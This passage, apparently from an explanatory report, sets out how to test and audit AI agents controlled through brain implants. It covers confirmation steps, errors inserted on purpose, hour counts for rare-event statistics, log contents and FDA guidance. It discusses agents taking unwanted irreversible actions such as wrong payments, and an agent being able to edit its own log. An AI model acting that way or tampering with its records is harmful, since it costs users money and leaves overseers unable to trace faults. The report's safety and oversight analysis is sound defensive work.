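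No simulated user will be entirely realistic, so a policy trained with simulated users should not decide whether to confirm the most harmful actions. A fixed rule can require confirmation for those, while training determines how to word the confirmation request and when to ask about less harmful actions.

### From recordings to live tests

Testing should start with recordings in chronological order. Developers train on the early sessions, set the thresholds on later ones, and test on the last without changing anything. If they shuffle the data, almost identical windows of brain activity end up in both training and testing. When Kim and Parker Jones kept their sessions in order, their decoders did far worse in the final test than during development. Developers should also report the worst session, because that is when the user most needs the safeguards.

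Next, a set of idle tests covers the activities in the table above with new material. The user reads unfamiliar letters, hears the unlock phrase in a different voice, and explains to someone how the system works. At least one activity should be absent from the training data, since daily life will include many that nobody thought of. If ten activities are tested for an hour each with no false activations, the average rate is probably below about 0.3 an hour. For any single activity, an hour without false activations shows only that the rate is probably below three an hour.

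The user can then try the whole system with harmless stand-ins, such as a copy of her bank's website that moves no money and an email account that sends nothing. This is the first stage at which the decoder, the agent and the confirmation all work together. Developers can see whether the agent picks the wrong bill, whether the confirmation arrives while she is looking elsewhere, and how long everything takes.

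Nagarajan suggests comparing ways of asking for confirmation by holding the decoded signals constant and varying only how the system assists the user. Replaying the same decoded commands to two versions of an agent would show which asks more often or prepares more wrong payments. But replay can't show how the user would have answered a question she never saw. To learn that, developers could randomly choose which version she uses each day.

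People may be less careful with pretend money than with real money, or more careful because they know they are being tested. Tests with such stand-ins are therefore more reliable for finding faults in the system than for predicting how carefully the user will check real actions.

### Inserting errors on purpose

A confirmation protects the user only if she notices when something is wrong. Researchers can measure this most directly by deliberately changing some commands and seeing whether she rejects them. She agrees beforehand that this will happen at unpredictable times, the system blocks the altered action whatever she answers, and the researchers tell her afterwards.

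The inserted errors should resemble real ones. To imitate a wrong command, the researchers could change "fifteen" to "fifty" or "now" to "not". To imitate a misread request, they could have the agent choose the disputed bill. To imitate a false activation, they could show a payment she never requested. They should report each kind of error separately, because she may catch nearly every unrequested payment but miss half of the wrong amounts.

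If she catches 45 of 50 inserted errors, her estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Narrowing that interval would take many more errors. People look harder when they expect mistakes, so a test in which one prompt in five is wrong will probably overestimate how carefully she checks at home. At a more natural rate of one in 30, 50 inserted errors would require 1,500 confirmations, which would take 500 days at three a day.

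A practical compromise is to collect most of the data in short sessions with frequent errors, then insert occasional errors during home use to see whether the user catches a smaller share of them. Developers must keep all altered commands out of the decoder's training data. Otherwise, an inserted error that the user overlooks will train the decoder to interpret her signals for "fifteen" as "fifty".

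### Home use and what to measure

The last stage is long-term use at home, starting with small spending limits. The agent can also record what it would have done without asking for confirmation. Testers can use this record to count the unwanted actions that reach the confirmation step, which should far outnumber those that get past it.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
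| Unwanted irreversible actions per 1,000 hours | Every one, even if the user later got her money back | The rate is low if she rarely uses the agent |
| Wanted actions blocked | Deliberate commands that never led to the action | She may stop trying commands that often fail |
| Questions per day | All prompts, including repeated ones | The number is low if the agent acts without asking |
| Time to completion | From the start of the command to the final action | An average hides the few tasks that take ten minutes |
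| Inserted errors caught | The share for each kind of error | The share is high when errors are frequent |
| Workload | Her ratings of effort and fatigue | She may skip the ratings on her worst days |

Researchers should report all of these measures together, since an agent that does nothing never takes an unwanted action. They should also count unwanted actions per 1,000 irreversible actions, so that a system doesn't look safe merely because its user rarely makes payments. Nagarajan adds measures including how often users override the system, how long corrections take, and whether users feel the result was really theirs.

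Somebody also has to notice the unwanted actions. If the user notices only half of them, the true rate is twice the recorded rate. She or someone she trusts should regularly compare her bank statements, sent messages and deleted files with what she remembers wanting.

### How many hours are enough

Suppose unwanted actions happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

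$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, researchers therefore need about 3,000 hours without a single unwanted action. Each event raises the requirement:

| Unwanted actions seen | Hours needed to show a rate below one per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

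Casey Harrell used a speech implant for about 3,800 hours over nearly two years, the longest use reported. If an agent had been connected the whole time and had taken no unwanted irreversible actions, the upper limit on the rate of such actions would be 0.79 per 1,000 hours. A single unwanted action would have raised it to 1.25. One person can therefore complete a test of this size, but only just. Harrell's hours also span several versions of his decoder, and hours with an old version are weak evidence about a new one. An agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months might never reach 3,000 hours unchanged.

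One unwanted irreversible action per 1,000 hours is not a strict standard either. It allows nearly six a year for someone who uses the system 16 hours a day. To show that the rate for such a user is below one in ten years, researchers would need about 175,000 hours without an event, which is 30 people using the system 16 hours a day for a year.

Pooling several people's hours is quicker but can hide the fact that the system works badly for one of them. Suppose ten people each use it for 300 hours. For nine of them it never takes an unwanted action, and for the tenth it takes an average of five per 1,000 hours. There is a 22% chance that the test records no unwanted actions at all. The researchers would then correctly conclude that the average rate across the group is below one per 1,000 hours, even though the tenth person's rate is five times that limit.

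Such counts are already difficult in implant research. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed evidence on medical complications and found that studies were small, shared some participants, and measured time at risk inconsistently. Studies of agents could avoid this inconsistency by reporting how many hours the agent was able to act, with waking and sleeping hours separate.

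Developers can estimate a very low rate of unwanted actions by measuring how often each step fails. Suppose the gate opens by mistake once in ten hours, one false opening in 50 leads to an irreversible request, and the user mistakenly approves one such request in 20. Multiplying these gives 0.1 unwanted actions per 1,000 hours. A few hundred hours would be enough to measure the first rate well, and inserted errors can help measure the last. The estimate is too low if the steps tend to fail together, for example because the user is half asleep, so developers still need to check it against long home use.

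### What the log must contain

Suppose the woman says she wanted to send Anna £15, but her account shows a payment of £50. An investigator has to trace the payment back through every step to find out what happened.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Was she giving a command? | The brain signal around that time, the gate's score and threshold, and when the system unlocked |
| Did the decoder get it right? | The leading candidates and their probabilities, before and after the language model |
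| Did the agent understand it? | The text the agent received, the information it looked up and its plan |
| Did she approve this payment? | An exact copy of the prompt, how long it was visible, her answer and the signal behind it |
| Did she try to cancel? | The signals during the waiting period, including attempts too weak to register |
| What did the agent do? | The instruction it sent to the bank and the bank's reply |
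| Which system was running? | The versions of the decoder, language model and agent, all settings, and the last calibration |

In this case, the log might show that the brain signal favoured "fifteen", that the language model changed it to "fifty", and that the prompt appeared for two seconds before the decoder registered a "yes". The investigator would know that the decoding failed and that the user had hardly any time to notice. If the log held only the final text and the word "approved", the user would appear to have changed her mind.

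All the log entries need to use the same clock, because a difference of one second could make an answer seem to come before its question. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The user should control the recordings of raw brain signals, which need only cover the moments around irreversible actions. The much smaller text record can cover the whole day.

Kim and Parker Jones designed their robot monitor, GUARDIAN, to produce a record that links the decoded intention to the plan and the robot's action. This record covers several rows of the table. But GUARDIAN has no confirmation step, so its record can't show whether the user approved anything. Even a perfect log could establish only that the user's brain signal resembled her usual "yes", and whether she meant it would still have to be inferred.

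### What regulators require

In May 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published nonbinding guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation. It recommends how companies should test a device before and during clinical trials. FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* lists it as the agency's final guidance on these implants. The guidance does not cover EEG headsets or other BCIs without an implant.

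The guidance recommends following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The company lists each hazard with its possible causes, explains what it has done to reduce the risk, and justifies accepting the remaining risk. No failure of a single component should create an unacceptable risk. If the user of an agent gives and confirms commands through the same decoder, a fault in that decoder could produce a payment command the user never intended and also confirm it. Confirming through a separate channel would remove that single point of failure.

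The FDA also warns that people can misread or misunderstand a device even when it works as designed. The prompt that shows "£50" too briefly is one such hazard. Another international standard, IEC 62366-1, sets out a process for finding and reducing these problems. The FDA typically does not require a full usability validation before an early feasibility study, but it may require one before a company can sell the device.

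Other recommendations that fit the protocol above are that companies should test BCIs in realistic home conditions, train carers, and follow participants for at least a year. At eight hours a day, a year comes to 2,920 hours, just under the 3,000 that the 3/n rule requires for a rate below one per 1,000 hours. Companies should also plan for hazards from software updates. Where they can't test the complete system, they should explain how they would trace a malfunction to the component that caused it.

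The recommended criteria for trial participants make it harder to test confirmations on the people who need them most. The criteria include being able to communicate by speech or by typing on a computer, and they exclude people who depend on a ventilator. A company can propose different criteria if it justifies them, but if it keeps the defaults, it will test its safeguards mainly on people who have another way to say yes or no.

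The guidance treats computers as one of the things a BCI may control, so its general advice on risk and software would apply to a computer running an agent. But its recommendations on risk, software and usability don't mention AI agents, set a limit on unwanted actions or require confirmation. The FDA advises companies to ask for feedback on components the guidance doesn't describe before applying to start a trial. Neuralink or any other company that wanted to include an agent in a trial could do this now.

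The rules may change. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposed approach as competency-based. The discussion paper imposes no duties. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is also among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

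Implants are moving beyond research trials, and clinical patients may have no research team checking their logs. Chu reports in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* that China's regulator cleared an implanted BCI made by Neuracle in March 2026, and calls it the world's first invasive system cleared for clinical use.

An agent could also reach an implant user without being part of the medical device. Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*, reports that the FDA has allowed Paradromics, a US implant company, to connect trial participants' own laptops, tablets and phones to its system. The company can add compatible devices after an agreed testing process, without seeking approval for each one. This helps people who want to use the same computer for work and family life. But a personal laptop can run an AI agent, and Shryock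 mentions no condition that covers one. The implant company may not know that an agent is carrying out the user's commands, and the agent's developer may not know that they come from a brain implant.
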